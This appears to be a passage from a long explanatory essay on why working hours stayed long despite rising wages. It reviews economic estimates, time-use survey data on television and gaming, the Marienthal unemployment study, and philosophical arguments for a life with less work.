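To estimate σ, economists need to observe people at very different wages. *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues, 2019) compared 48 countries. Adults in the poorest third of countries worked an average of 28.2 hours a week, counting those without jobs, compared with 21.7 in the middle third and 19.1 in the richest.

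Rich countries also tax more, so Bick and colleagues had to separate the effect of taxes from the effect of income. They put each income group's actual taxes and benefits into the model and set σ to 1.23, the value that reproduced the fall in hours. At that value, a 10 percent raise reduces hours by about 1 percent. Giving the poorest countries the productivity of the richest, with taxes unchanged, would remove 6.5 hours of the 9.1-hour gap between them. Giving them rich countries' taxes and benefits, with productivity unchanged, would remove 3.6. The two effects overlap, so they add up to more than the total. Income matters more because productivity differs 16-fold between the two groups, while taxes as a share of output differ only about twofold.

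The weakness of this method is that it attributes to σ everything that taxes do not explain. The model omits schools, pensions and limits on the working week, all of which are more extensive in rich countries. The typical week also did not shorten steadily with income. Between the poorest and the middle third, hours per worker rose from 38.4 to 41.3, and hours per adult fell only because fewer adults worked. Gethin and Saez found that income explains only a small part of the variation in hours between countries. Some of the lowest figures come from France, South Africa and Afghanistan, and some of the highest from Madagascar, Vietnam and China.

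Still, researchers using different data have found income effects of about the same size. The economic historian Robert Whaples compared American cities in 1919 and found that hours were 0.05 to 0.13 percent lower where wages were 1 percent higher. A 1966 study of 18 countries found a difference of 0.107 percent. These comparisons have problems of their own, since high-wage cities differ from low-wage ones in other ways, but they make it more likely that the income effect is real and small.

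The long historical record also fits a small effect. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2016), Boppart and Krusell found that hours per person in 25 countries fell by a little under half a percent a year from 1870 to 1998. They regard the postwar United States as an exception, where hours per adult held steady only because many more people took jobs. They conclude that Keynes was right that hours would fall but "wildly off" about how much. At the 0.3 to 0.5 percent annual decline they consider typical, a 47-hour week would shrink to between 28 and 35 hours in a century.

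If σ is near 1.23, the forecasters were wrong to expect people's appetite for goods to fade much faster than it did. Wages would have to rise more than 60,000-fold before a worker with that σ chose a 15-hour week.

### Why people kept wanting more

The model takes σ as given, so the preference view also needs an explanation of why people kept wanting more money so much. One obvious explanation is new products. Computers didn't exist for anyone to buy in 1930, and some new goods become hard to go without. Nearly half of American households had a telephone in 1930, and Friedman notes that as everyone else got one, people without a telephone were cut off. He also notes that once builders laid out cities for cars, people living there needed a car. But he doubts that new products can explain why hours stopped falling around 1970, because new products would have had to start arriving faster just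 then, and nobody has shown that they did.

Keynes knew that people compare themselves with their neighbors, but he saw this as a desire to feel superior. The economist Robert Frank argues that comparison matters even to people with no such desire. A candidate who wants to look good in a job interview needs a suit about as good as the other candidates' suits. Parents who want a good school must outbid other parents for a house near it. If everyone works longer to pay for such a house, prices go up and the same children end up in the same schools. Each family has made a sensible choice, but all would be better off if they had agreed to work less.

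People also get used to what they have. The economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo argue that humans evolved to judge their circumstances against what they are used to, so the pleasure of a gain fades and people pursue the next one. In *Revisiting Keynes' Predictions About Work and Leisure*, by Kaplan, Aitken and colleagues, the consulting psychologist George Alliger similarly suggests that as people become more secure, they raise their idea of what counts as a basic need. Adapting in this way would keep σ low however rich people became.

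In *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970), the Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued that goods take time to use, and that as wages rise, people try to get more out of each free hour by filling it with more goods. They also have to spend time choosing, maintaining and repairing them. This explains why someone with a boat, a garden and a season ticket might feel rushed. It is less convincing as an explanation of long working hours, because owning goods that take time to use also gives people a reason to work less.

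Rising standards at home used up some of the time that machines saved on chores. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that the washing machine replaced laundresses and servants more than it reduced housewives' work, and that families changed their clothes more often once washing was easy. Garey and Valerie Ramey found in *The Rug Rat Race* (2010) that American mothers were also spending more time on child care than in the mid-1990s, about nine more hours a week for the college-educated and more than four for the less educated. They suggest that parents were competing for places at selective colleges, and they found no comparable rise in Canada, where college admission is less competitive. Part of the American increase may come from changes in how surveys recorded child care. If the Rameys are right, parents were competing as in Frank's school example,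 but with hours instead of money.

### Employers who offer pay but not time

In *The Overworked American*, Juliet Schor disputes the view that people chose goods, arguing that workers learn to want what employers give them. When productivity rises, employers pass on some of the gain as pay but rarely as free time. Workers get used to spending the money, so they come to depend on the long hours needed to earn it.

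Employers have a reason to prefer fewer people working longer hours. If health insurance costs a firm $8,000 a year per employee, three people working 27 hours a week cost $8,000 a year more to insure than two people working 40, for about the same amount of work. A firm that pays fixed salaries also pays nothing extra when an employee works another hour.

There is good evidence that employers largely set the hours. In *Work Hours Mismatch*, Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2024) used payroll records from Washington State, which unusually include hours as well as pay. They compared the hours the same people worked for different employers and found that workers have little say over their hours while they stay in a job. People who preferred long hours were only slightly more likely than others to work for employers who offered them. If workers could freely choose jobs with the hours they wanted,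 that difference should have been much larger.

Schor also argued that American hours were rising. In *The Great American Time Squeeze*, Leete-Guy and Schor found that fully employed Americans did 138 more hours of paid work a year in 1989 than in 1969. This figure excludes people who could not get as much work as they wanted, a group that grew from 7.2 to 14.5 percent of the labor force. Including them, the increase was 53 hours, and men's hours fell by 20. Women accounted for the rise, mostly by working more weeks of the year. Whaples reports that few economists accept Schor's conclusion that the workweek grew substantially. However, her argument about employers does not depend on that conclusion, since firms can refuse to shorten the workweek without lengthening it.

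In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that firms create demand for their products through advertising, so a worker who picks overtime to buy a new car may be acting on a want that the carmaker produced. He also thought that private goods crowded out public ones, such as parks and schools, because nobody had a comparable profit motive to advertise those. If he was right, we can't tell from workers' choices whether long hours serve them. But economists have never agreed on how much advertising raises total demand. The argument also fits poorly with Friedman's figures, which show that the American workweek kept shrinking until 1970, through the first two decades of television commercials.

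Friedman's own explanation fits the timing better. The economy kept growing after 1973, but most of the gains went to people at the top, so the typical worker never received the raise that might have paid for a shorter week. The hourly wage of ordinary American workers, in 2013 dollars, rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, but was only $20.13 in 2013. Median family income grew by 2.8 percent a year before 1973 and by 0.3 percent a year afterward. This explanation is still a version of the preference view, because it assumes that workers would have bought more leisure if they could have afforded it.

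Friedman's account probably explains only a few hours a week. If wages had kept rising at their earlier rate of 2.1 percent a year until 2013, they would have more than doubled again. With σ at 1.23, that would have reduced a 39-hour week to about 36. His account also fits the typical worker better than it fits those who gained from rising inequality. College graduates were among those who gained, yet male graduates lost leisure over the same decades, while men who had not finished high school gained it.

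### The thirty-hour bill and the six-hour day at Kellogg

Hunnicutt argues that Americans once wanted shorter hours and that business and government talked them out of it. In his account, businessmen and economists in the 1920s began to see more leisure as a threat to growth and promoted a "gospel of consumption." The Depression revived the idea of sharing out the work. In the spring of 1933 the Senate voted 53 to 30 for a bill by Hugo Black to limit the working week to thirty hours. President Roosevelt supported the plan at first but backed away after business leaders warned of disaster. He was also uneasy about a clause banning imports made by people who worked longer hours. He promoted the National Industrial Recovery Act instead. About half the employees covered by its industry codes got a 40-hour week, and nearly 40 percent got a longer one.

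The bill shows how much support a short week could attract when a quarter of the labor force had no job. It is weaker evidence of what people with secure jobs wanted, and Whaples points out that Hunnicutt's history of the period relies heavily on what intellectuals said, rather than what workers or employers said. After the war, union leaders occasionally announced a new campaign for shorter hours, but found that most of their members did not want shorter hours.

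The cereal maker Kellogg is a better test, because its workers could vote on their hours. The company had introduced a six-hour day during the Depression and lengthened it during the war. In 1946, 87 percent of the women and 71 percent of the men voted to go back to six hours. Opinion later turned, and by 1957 most departments had switched to eight-hour shifts, leaving about a quarter of the workforce, mostly women, on six. The last department gave up the six-hour day in 1985.

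Workers told Hunnicutt that they needed the money to buy things and keep up with the neighbors. Some men said that their wives disliked having them around the house or kept finding them jobs to do. Management also pushed workers toward the longer day as the cost of benefits such as health insurance grew, so the case doesn't clearly show that people who tried more free time preferred more money. Whaples adds that people tend to reinterpret their past choices to make sense of them.

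### Would workers accept less pay for a shorter week?

Four-day-week trials rarely answer this question because they usually keep pay unchanged. Spain's contested 2025 plan for a 37.5-hour week, described in New Labor Forum, would also keep pay unchanged. Surveys can ask the question directly. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large yearly survey of households, asks people how many hours they would choose to work if their income changed accordingly. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) analyzed the 2019 answers of 8,388 full-time employees. More than two-thirds wanted to work less, nearly a quarter were content, and fewer than one in ten wanted to work more. In a similar British survey, which ran from 1991 to 2008, 35 to 40 percent of full-time employees wanted fewer hours at the same hourly pay.

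These answers depend heavily on the wording. Another large German survey, the Mikrozensus, asks people whether they would like to reduce their hours "with correspondingly lower earnings." About 5 percent say yes, 5 percent want more hours, and 90 percent want neither. Jarosch and colleagues suspect that people take the Mikrozensus question to be about changes they are actually trying to make, but answer the first survey's question as if they had a free choice. The explicit mention of lower earnings in the Mikrozensus may also matter. The results of a third German survey, from July 2024, fall in between. Half of employees wanted shorter hours, and 34 percent would accept lower earnings in return for more vacation.

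Even the German figures most favorable to the constraint view support it only in part. Full-time employees worked 42.7 hours a week on average and wanted to work 37.5. If they had all worked the hours they wanted, their average week would have fallen by about five hours and still been two and a half times as long as the one Keynes imagined. Desired hours have also shown no clear trend since 1985.

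Schor's argument was about the United States, where the evidence is even weaker. She and Leete-Guy cite a 1989 poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans said they would give up some of their pay, 13 percent on average, for more free time. But when Jarosch and colleagues surveyed Americans in April 2024, specifying that hourly pay would stay the same, they found far more people who wanted longer hours than in Germany or Britain.

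Lachowska and colleagues reached a similar result without surveying workers. They looked at which employers people in Washington State moved to, assuming that workers move toward jobs they like better. Among employers who paid the same hourly wage, workers tended to prefer the ones with longer hours. From these moves, they calculated that workers in their prime would work one more hour for 50 to 60 percent of their usual wage, so the typical employer was giving them fewer hours than they wanted. People in low-wage jobs, shops and restaurants were the most constrained. The method could mislead if employers with long hours are better in ways the records do not show, although the result held after adjustments for fringe benefits and job stability. The result also agrees with an experiment in which Walmart employees rated hypothetical job offers and valued extra hours above every other benefit.

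So American employers do limit workers' choices, as Schor said, but when they limit the hours of the low-paid, it is usually by giving them less work than they want. Her view may hold better for professionals. In the 1989 polls, 70 percent of people earning at least $30,000 said they would give up a day's pay for a day off each week, compared with 48 percent of those earning $20,000. In Germany, the gap between actual and desired hours was over eight hours a week for people taking home about €5,000 a month, and three or four hours for those taking home €1,000.

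Partners in law firms cannot easily see which young lawyers are committed, so they treat long hours as a sign of commitment. A lawyer who would gladly take less pay for a shorter week has to hide that preference and work as long as everyone else. Economists who surveyed law firms in the 1990s found the overwork that this theory predicts. The theory would help explain why the best-educated Americans have lost leisure while their pay has risen.

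### Why Europeans came to work less

According to figures quoted by Whaples, employees in twelve Western European countries worked an average of 2,170 hours in 1950, compared with 1,908 in the United States. By 1979 both averaged about 1,700 hours, and Europeans later came to have more free time than Americans. Much of the difference is vacation. Around 1990 Western Europeans had four to six weeks a year, while American workers averaged about two.

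The economist Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that taxes explain nearly all of the difference in working hours between the United States and countries such as Germany and France. He estimated that in the 1990s taxes took about 60 percent of the value of an extra hour of work in Germany or France, compared with about 40 percent in the United States, so a German gave up less by taking the afternoon off. This explanation works only if the government returns the money in benefits or services. Otherwise people also feel poorer, which makes them want to work more. Bick and colleagues accept that taxes may be the main reason hours differ among rich countries, though they think income matters more between poor and rich ones. But Prescott's explanation requires people to respond to taxes far more strongly than most studies of individual workers find.

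Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote replied in 2005 that European unions and labor laws had shortened hours, partly in the hope of saving jobs as industries declined. More recent evidence supports their view. In *Global Working Hours*, Gethin and Saez (2025) found that prime-age adults work less where labor taxes are higher. But most high-tax countries also regulated hours, and the link disappeared when Gethin and Saez controlled for working-time rules and the share of workers in formal jobs.

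The rules may reflect what people wanted rather than override it, since voters who value free time are more likely to elect governments that protect it. German workers ask for shorter weeks more often than American workers do, which suggests that employers' refusal to shorten hours doesn't fully explain the difference between the two countries. If it did, we would expect Americans to ask more often, because they work longer.

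A law can also give people shorter hours that they would be afraid to ask for alone. The surveys ask workers about changing their own hours while everyone else's stay the same. A young lawyer might turn down a 35-hour week on those terms, for fear of never making partner, but still vote for one that applied to the whole firm.

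## The view that entertainment took the free hours

A taste for goods and the terms employers offer may explain why the working week stayed long, but not what people did with the free time they gained. One answer, which predates television, was that people would spend it on commercial entertainment.

### Warnings from before television

Two American writers between the wars came close to describing how people now spend their free time. George Cutten, a university president, argued in *The Threat of Leisure* (1926) that businessmen had noticed the new leisure of ordinary people, who were hardly aware of it themselves. He thought cities were too crowded for people to enjoy themselves at home, so they went out and paid for amusement, and businesses decided what was on offer. Cutten wrote that America had "turned its leisure over to commerce to be exploited for profit" (quoted in Veal).

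Jay Nash predicted in *Spectatoritis* (1932) that man, given leisure, would become "a listener, a watcher." He divided a person's time into work, recuperation and creative pursuits. Shorter hours would leave more time for creative pursuits, but he expected people to spend it recuperating, telling themselves that they needed far more rest than they did.

Cutten and Nash foresaw much the same result but disagreed about the cause. Cutten blamed the sellers, along with cities that gave people little else to do, while Nash blamed a human weakness for sitting back. In 1938 the British writer Henry Durant argued that dull industrial work left people looking to their spare time for a purpose in life, and that the "machinery of amusement" sold them daydreams instead.

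Forecasts depend on why people spend their free hours on entertainment. If they do it because the entertainment is appealing, better entertainment will take more of their time whatever else they could be doing. If they do it because they have nothing better to do, then more company, money or places to go would lead them to spend some of those hours on other things.

### What fills leisure now

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) found that Americans aged 15 and over averaged 5.2 hours of leisure a day in 2025 and spent half of it watching television. These are the latest American figures, and they come from about 6,100 people who each described one day. The survey counts television, games, reading, sport, relaxing, outings and seeing people face to face as leisure, but not meals, gardening, pets, religion or volunteering.

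| Minutes a day, 2025 | All leisure | Television | Games and computer | Socializing | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 15 and over | 310 | 157 | 37 | 35 | 16 |
| Aged 15–19 | 340 | 89 | 92 | 38 | – |
| Aged 35–44 | 233 | 106 | 26 | 35 | 13 |
| Aged 65–74 | 414 | 252 | 26 | 33 | 28 |
| High school, no college | 341 | 202 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 276 | 130 | 26 | 36 | 23 |
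| Full-time, lowest-paid quarter | 252 | 118 | 39 | 33 | 10 |
| Full-time, highest-paid quarter | 223 | 107 | 22 | 29 | 14 |

(The education rows cover people aged 25 and over. The Bureau does not publish a reading figure for teenagers because too few reported any.)

The share of leisure spent watching television varies most with age, from about a quarter among teenagers to three-fifths among people aged 65 to 74. Education matters too. High school graduates watch over an hour a day more than people with degrees, which accounts for all of their extra leisure. Pay makes little difference. Among full-time workers, the best-paid and worst-paid quarters both spend just under half of their leisure watching television. Every group spends about half an hour a day socializing, however much leisure it has.

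Over the ten years to 2025, average time spent socializing fell from 41 minutes a day to 35, and the share of people who socialized on a given day fell from 38 percent to 30. Games and leisure computer use, a category that includes social media, rose from 25 minutes to 37.

The economist Lukasz Rachel, in *Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change* (2022), puts American television viewing at an hour and a half a day by the mid-1960s. Diary studies of that period did not cover people over 65, so the fair comparison is with Americans aged 20 to 64, who watched about 2.2 hours a day in 2025 (a rough average across the age groups), or about five more hours a week. Leisure grew by only about four hours a week between the mid-1960s and the early 2000s. The dates and methods don't match exactly, but the extra viewing seems to have taken as much time as the whole gain in leisure, and perhaps some from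 older pastimes as well.

The internet's spread across Germany in the 2000s also had a significant effect on leisure time, according to a 2014 study by Falck and colleagues that Rachel cites.

### What the diaries miss

The American survey records only a person's primary activity, the one they name as the main thing they were doing. If someone watches a film while scrolling through a phone, the interviewer asks which was the main activity and, if the person can't say, records whichever they mentioned first. The survey makes an exception for childcare, which it records even when it is a secondary activity, but not for phone use.

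The leisure figures also leave out some phone use. The Bureau groups texting and video calls with telephone calls and mail, outside leisure, and counts only face-to-face contact as socializing. Someone who now texts a friend for half an hour instead of visiting her is therefore recorded as having less leisure and socializing less. Such changes may account for some of the six-minute fall in socializing.

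Other evidence suggests that the diaries miss a lot. A large survey of internet users that Rachel cites found that people on social media spent more than two hours a day on it in 2020, while the American diaries show 37 minutes for social media, games and other leisure computing combined. The two figures cover different people, and people's estimates of their own habits can be badly wrong. Phone logs would be a better check because they can time every session, but they don't show whether a message was for work or a joke, or whether the television was on. Adding phone time to diary time would also count the same minutes twice, so heavy phone use doesn't mean that people have more leisure than the diaries show.

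The 2025 survey also has a smaller problem. The federal government shut down that autumn, so there are no diaries for September 30 to November 11. The Bureau filled the gap by giving extra weight to diaries from later in the quarter. For this to change the annual average for television by six minutes, viewing on the 43 missing days would have to differ by about 50 minutes a day from viewing on the days used to replace them. That seems unlikely, although federal workers on forced leave may well have watched more.

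### Leisure luxuries

Economists have tried to explain why people use so much of their extra free time for screens rather than for playing the violin or seeing friends. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, adapted an idea from the study of consumer spending. When people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on luxuries such as restaurant meals. Similarly, a **leisure luxury** is an activity that takes up a larger share of people's leisure as their total leisure grows.

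In their model, a person who spends h hours on an activity gets this much satisfaction from it:

(θh)^(1 − 1/η) / (1 − 1/η)

The quality of an activity is θ (theta), which goes up when, for example, a better games console comes out. η (eta) measures how slowly people tire of the activity. If someone doubles the time they spend on it, the next minute is worth 50 percent less when η is 1, but only 29 percent less when η is 2. People divide their leisure so that the last minute of each activity is worth the same to them. When they get more leisure, a disproportionate share goes to activities they tire of slowly. If total leisure rises by 1 percent, the percentage rise in time spent on an activity equals its η divided by the time-weighted average η of all activities.

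To estimate these figures, Aguiar and colleagues needed people whose leisure had changed for reasons unrelated to their hobbies. They studied the 2000s, especially the Great Recession, when some states and industries lost far more work than others. Because each diary covers one day, and most people skip most activities on any given day, they averaged the diaries of similar people. For men aged 21 to 30, they sorted 6,780 diaries into 281 groups by education, industry, region and period. They counted sleep, meals and personal care beyond seven hours a day as leisure.

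| Young men's activity | Rise in time when leisure rises 1% | Minutes out of each extra hour |
|---|---|---|
| Games and other leisure computing | 2.48% | 11 |
| Television and films | 1.19% | 19 |
| Other leisure | 0.97% | 8 |
| Sleep, meals, personal care | 0.76% | 18 |
| Socializing | 0.46% | 3 |

The last column multiplies each percentage by the activity's average share of young men's leisure. Computing is by far the strongest luxury, but young men still spend more of each new hour on television because it already makes up a larger share of their leisure. For women and older men, computing is a weaker luxury, with figures between 1.4 and 1.8.

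These estimates support Nash's prediction fairly well, but they have a weakness that bears on why it came true. The model assumes that people can do as much of anything as they like. A man who loses his job may want to see his friends on Tuesday afternoon, but they are at work. His diary will show little extra socializing, so the model will imply that he tires of company quickly.

### Did video games keep young men from work?

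Young men's leisure rose by 2.3 hours a week between 2004–7 and 2014–17, while their paid work fell by 1.8 hours. Their recreational computer use rose by more than their total leisure did, from 3.3 hours a week to 6.1, and gaming made up two-thirds of that increase. These figures alone don't show whether young men played more because they had less work or worked less because the games had improved.

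Aguiar and colleagues found that young men's computing time grew by 60 percent, measured on a logarithmic scale. To estimate how much of that growth came from having more leisure, they compared it with time spent on sleep, meals and personal care, which they assumed had not improved. Time on those activities rose by 6.7 percent. Computing time responds 3.3 times as strongly to extra leisure, so extra leisure alone would have raised it by 22 percent. They attribute the other 38 points to better games and computers. Extra leisure is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because young men's total time on all other leisure fell.

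They then estimated the effect on work. Better computing made an hour of young men's free time 2.5 percent more valuable, which should affect their willingness to work about as much as a 2.5 percent pay cut. Using other economists' estimates of how people respond to pay, they concluded that better computing reduced young men's working hours by 2.2 percent, or about 50 minutes a week. That is nearly half of the actual fall in their hours, and nearly three-quarters of the gap between that fall and older men's.

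The result is less certain than those fractions suggest. With other reasonable settings for the model, the effect ranges from 1.5 to 5.2 percent, and even with the original settings the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about 4 percent. The method also treats any general change in taste as an improvement in technology. If young men turned to games because they could no longer find jobs, marry or afford a home of their own, the method would count that as an effect of better games. Still, it attributes to better computing only about a tenth of the roughly 10 percent fall in young men's working hours during the Great Recession.

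Aguiar and colleagues also left out habit, because single-day diaries can't show it. They suggest that someone who takes up gaming during a recession may become skilled at it or attached to it, and then be slower to return to work when jobs come back.

### Cheaper recreation and shorter hours

Entertainment might have affected everyone's working hours, not only those of young men. *Cheap Thrills* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2020) starts with the fall in the price of entertainment. Allowing for inflation and better quality, a television set costs about a thousandth of what it did in the 1950s. A ticket to a silent film in 1919 cost about as much as a month of streaming does now. The price of recreation as a whole has fallen by more than half since 1900, relative to other things people buy.

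Recreation goods take time to enjoy, so when they get cheaper, free time becomes more attractive relative to pay. Kopytov and colleagues looked for this effect in 42 countries. Recreation prices fell in all of them, and hours per worker fell in all but three. Where recreation prices fell one percentage point a year faster, hours per person fell about a quarter of a point a year faster. They conclude that cheaper recreation shortened work about a third as much as rising incomes did.

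Other economists' estimates for the United States vary. John Owen attributed a quarter of the fall in working hours between 1900 and 1961 to cheaper recreation and the rest to higher wages, the same one-to-three ratio. Guillaume Vandenbroucke, using a different model for 1900 to 1950, attributed only 7 percent to cheaper recreation. The timing also fits the view poorly, because American recreation prices have fallen fairly steadily since 1900 but the full-time week stopped shrinking around 1970.

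The theory is better at explaining why less educated Americans gained leisure while better-paid graduates did not. Kopytov and colleagues point out that people who did not finish high school spend more of their recreation budget on audio and video equipment, which has become much cheaper. The most educated spend more of theirs on lessons, club memberships and admission tickets, many of which have become more expensive. The researchers estimate that these price changes explain much of the growing gap in leisure, and that wages alone would have narrowed it.

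If this theory is right, entertainment gave people a reason to work less, which brought working hours closer to the forecasts, so it can't explain why the working week stayed so long. It can only explain why people's free time looks so little like Keynes's "art of life."

### Entertainment that costs nothing

Much entertainment is free to use. A television channel paid for by commercials is an **attention-funded product**, which earns money from the time people spend on it, usually through advertising. In Rachel's model of why firms invest in such products, companies compete partly by making their brands familiar, which requires people's attention. Other firms attract that attention by inventing free things to watch and use, and sell it to advertisers. Once a program or an app exists, another million people can use it at almost no extra cost, so an industry that spends little compared with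 the whole economy can fill a great many hours.

In its simplest version, the model gives a person's satisfaction as

log c + M^ζ × (1 − h)

where c is consumption, h is the share of time spent working and M is the number of free products. ζ (zeta) measures how much more people enjoy their leisure when they have more products to choose from. As M grows, each free hour becomes more enjoyable and people work less. Rachel sets ζ at 0.33, which means that doubling the number of free products shortens working time by about a fifth.

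The model shows that Cutten's mechanism is coherent, since firms can profit from taking up people's time without charging them anything. It doesn't show that free entertainment shortened working time. Rachel chose 0.33 to match the long-run fall in hours of about 0.4 percent a year, and the model would fit just as well if something else had caused the fall.

Rachel is less gloomy than Cutten about the result. Advertisers pay for attention whether or not viewers enjoy themselves, so firms have too little reason to invest in free products that people would value highly. The model suggests that firms usually make too few of these products. It assumes, rather than shows, that people choose what is good for them.

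The legal scholar John Newman (2026), in *Attention Capitalism*, disputes the idea that market forces made this business inevitable. He argues that general laws governing trade, including property law, shaped how everyday activities moved into markets where people give attention instead of money. If so, nobody could have predicted today's leisure from technology alone, and people might have spent their free time differently under different laws.

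### A pull, or nothing better to do?

Television may simply fill time that has no better use. A retired man whose friends have died or moved away may watch for four hours because the alternative is an empty room. The American survey offers a rough test, because people have extra leisure for different reasons:

| Comparison, 2025 | Extra leisure a day | Share to television | Share to socializing |
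|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time workers: weekends and holidays against weekdays | 2.8 hours | 44% | 22% |
| People without jobs against full-time workers | 2.7 hours | 62% | 4% |
| People aged 65–74 against people aged 35–44 | 3.0 hours | 81% | none |

(Calculated from the Bureau of Labor Statistics averages.)

On a Saturday, when most other people are also free, full-time workers spend a fair part of their extra time socializing. People who are free while others work spend most of theirs watching television. People aged 65 to 74 show the same pattern within the week. They have over six and a half hours of leisure on an ordinary weekday and spend 26 minutes of it socializing. On weekends and holidays they have less than an hour more leisure, yet they socialize for 49 minutes. Older people could be watching so much television because they grew up with it, or because poor health keeps some of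 them at home, but neither reason explains why they socialize more on weekends. Many of them apparently would see more of other people if other people were free.

Entertainment can also draw people's time by itself. Aguiar and colleagues compared ordinary days with days when a major sporting event was on television, such as the Olympics or the football playoffs, adjusting for the day of the week and the month. People watched about 11 minutes more on event days, though presumably nothing else in their lives had changed. They did not cut back on computing or games, so the time came from something else. The increase is small beside two and a half hours of viewing, but it shows how people respond to one more attractive program when they already have plenty to watch.

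The arrival of television is a bigger test. According to Kopytov and colleagues, a 2018 study by Fenton and Koenig found that television substantially reduced how much Americans worked in the 1940s and 1950s, especially among older men. These men had jobs, so they were not just filling empty time. This is the best evidence here that entertainment draws people away from work. But it comes from a period when many homes had little entertainment beyond a radio, so it doesn't show how much further a better phone or game would draw people today.

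To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary the entertainment and the alternatives to it one at a time. If a new form of entertainment reached some towns years before others, they could measure how strongly it drew people in, as long as diaries recorded whether the time came from work, chores, sleep or friends. Aguiar and colleagues considered using the spread of broadband in this way but found that it had reached every American metropolitan area before their diaries began. To measure the effect of lacking alternatives, researchers could give some people a nearby club, free classes or a day off at the same time as their friends, while leaving their screens alone. If viewing fell sharply, people had mostly been watching television because they had little else to do. Following the same people into retirement, with both diaries and phone logs, would also show whether those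 who watch a lot of television at 70 already did so at 50.

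## The view that people need work itself

Some psychologists argue that paid work gives people things that leisure does not, so free time will disappoint them even if they can easily afford it. On this view, people who watch television because they have nothing better to do may be missing a job as well as friends who are free on weekdays.

The Austrian social psychologist Marie Jahoda gave this view its best-known form in the early 1980s. People take jobs for the money, which she called the manifest function of work, but she argued that a job also has five latent functions, or unintended benefits: a structure for the day and week, contact with people outside the family, a part in some shared purpose, status, and regular activity. A supermarket cashier who only wants the wages still has to be at the till by eight. She also meets people she would not otherwise talk to, helps supply the town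 with food, has an answer when someone asks what she does, and stays busy until four. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* that, in Jahoda's theory, everyone needs these five things, and hobbies and volunteering rarely supply enough of them.

### What happened in Marienthal

Jahoda had seen people lose their jobs all at once in Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 near Vienna that depended on one textile factory. The factory closed in 1929, and two years later only about one family in five had anyone in regular work. *Marienthal* (1933), by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes what the villagers did with their time.

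Their team of ten psychologists spent about 120 working days in the village, mostly in the winter and spring of 1931–32. They all took notes while helping the villagers by handing out clothes, teaching dressmaking and gymnastics, and running a free clinic. They compiled files on all 478 families, recorded 62 life stories, and had 80 people write down how they had spent a day. They also checked the records of the library, the shop and the clubs. They watched the main street from a hidden spot at a window and counted how often people stopped as they walked along it. Of the 68 men they counted, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with only five of the 32 women.

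The men had trouble accounting for their days. One wrote that he went into the field at ten, and for the next hour wrote only "In the meantime midday comes around." Others recorded a five-minute errand as taking an hour. Of every hundred men, 35 spent the morning mainly sitting at home, strolling or standing in the street, and 41 spent the afternoon that way. Another 15 or so were at the Workmen's Club, playing cards or chatting. Fewer than one in five did much housework or looked after children.

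With more free time, the villagers read less and took less part in politics and clubs. Library loans fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and had added books. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by 60 percent between 1927 and 1930, despite a reduced price for the unemployed, while a lighter paper that cost more lost only 27 percent. From 1927 to 1931 the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members and the athletic club lost half. The cremation society, which saved families from a sudden funeral bill, grew by 19 percent. Villagers also reported each other more often for working while on relief, with reports rising from nine in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and nearly all the extra accusations were false.

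The women were still busy all day running homes on very little money. Yet many wanted to go back to the factory, even though working there had meant doing the housework at night after their shifts. One 29-year-old said the wages were only part of the reason, and that a person shut up alone at home "isn't really alive." She had plenty to do and people who needed her, but she missed being around other people.

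Marienthal is good evidence that free time alone does not make people read more or join more clubs. It is weaker evidence that they needed work, because they had also become very poor. Family incomes had dropped to about a quarter of normal wages, and people's spirits closely followed what they had left:

| Attitude of the family | Share of families | Average monthly income per adult, in schillings |
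|---|---|---|
| Unbroken: active, with plans | 23% | 34 |
| Resigned: orderly, without hopes | 70% | 30 |
| Broken: in despair | 2% | 25 |
| Broken: apathetic | 5% | 19 |

(Income counts each child as a fraction of an adult.)

The shares are rough because the team had detailed descriptions of only the hundred neediest families and estimated the rest. In an earlier summary, *An unemployed village*, Lazarsfeld (1932) put 39 percent of the whole population in the broken group, which is close to the share among those hundred families.

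Other circumstances made it harder for the villagers to use their time. Anyone caught doing casual work could lose their relief money for a long period. Sixty people had emigrated, most of them under 40 and probably among the most energetic. Some activities recovered once the shock had passed. The theater club staged four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930. About fifty women came to the psychologists' dressmaking course, which was so popular that the team extended it. The women wanted something organized to go to, even if it was not a job.

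### The case for a life without jobs

Several philosophers think people would live better with far less paid work, or none. Bertrand Russell argued in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) that the rich had taught the poor to think of work as a virtue because the rich lived off that work. "The morality of work is the morality of slaves," he wrote. He asked readers to imagine an invention that lets pin makers produce twice as many pins an hour, when there are already as many pins as people need. Russell thought everyone should then work four hours instead of eight, but said that in practice half the workers lose their jobs and the other half are still overworked.

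Russell wanted a four-hour working day for everyone. Like Jay Nash, he noticed that people spent their evenings watching films and football, but he blamed their jobs for using up their energy. He thought that with more leisure and a better education they would take up active pastimes again. The American diaries don't support him so far, since people without jobs spend most of their extra leisure watching television. But many of them are short of money and company, and none of them grew up in a society that taught people how to use leisure.

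In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for most people and getting worse, because employers have too much power over workers' lives, jobs are insecure, pay is unfair, and work spills into free time. He would welcome machines taking it over, but he worries that they may also take over science and the solving of social problems, so that people's efforts no longer make much difference to the world. His preferred answer is a life of games, in the broad sense used by the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." For example, a climber chooses to climb to a summit that a helicopter could reach. Danaher thinks people could find skill, friendship and achievement in such activities even if nothing else depended on the result.

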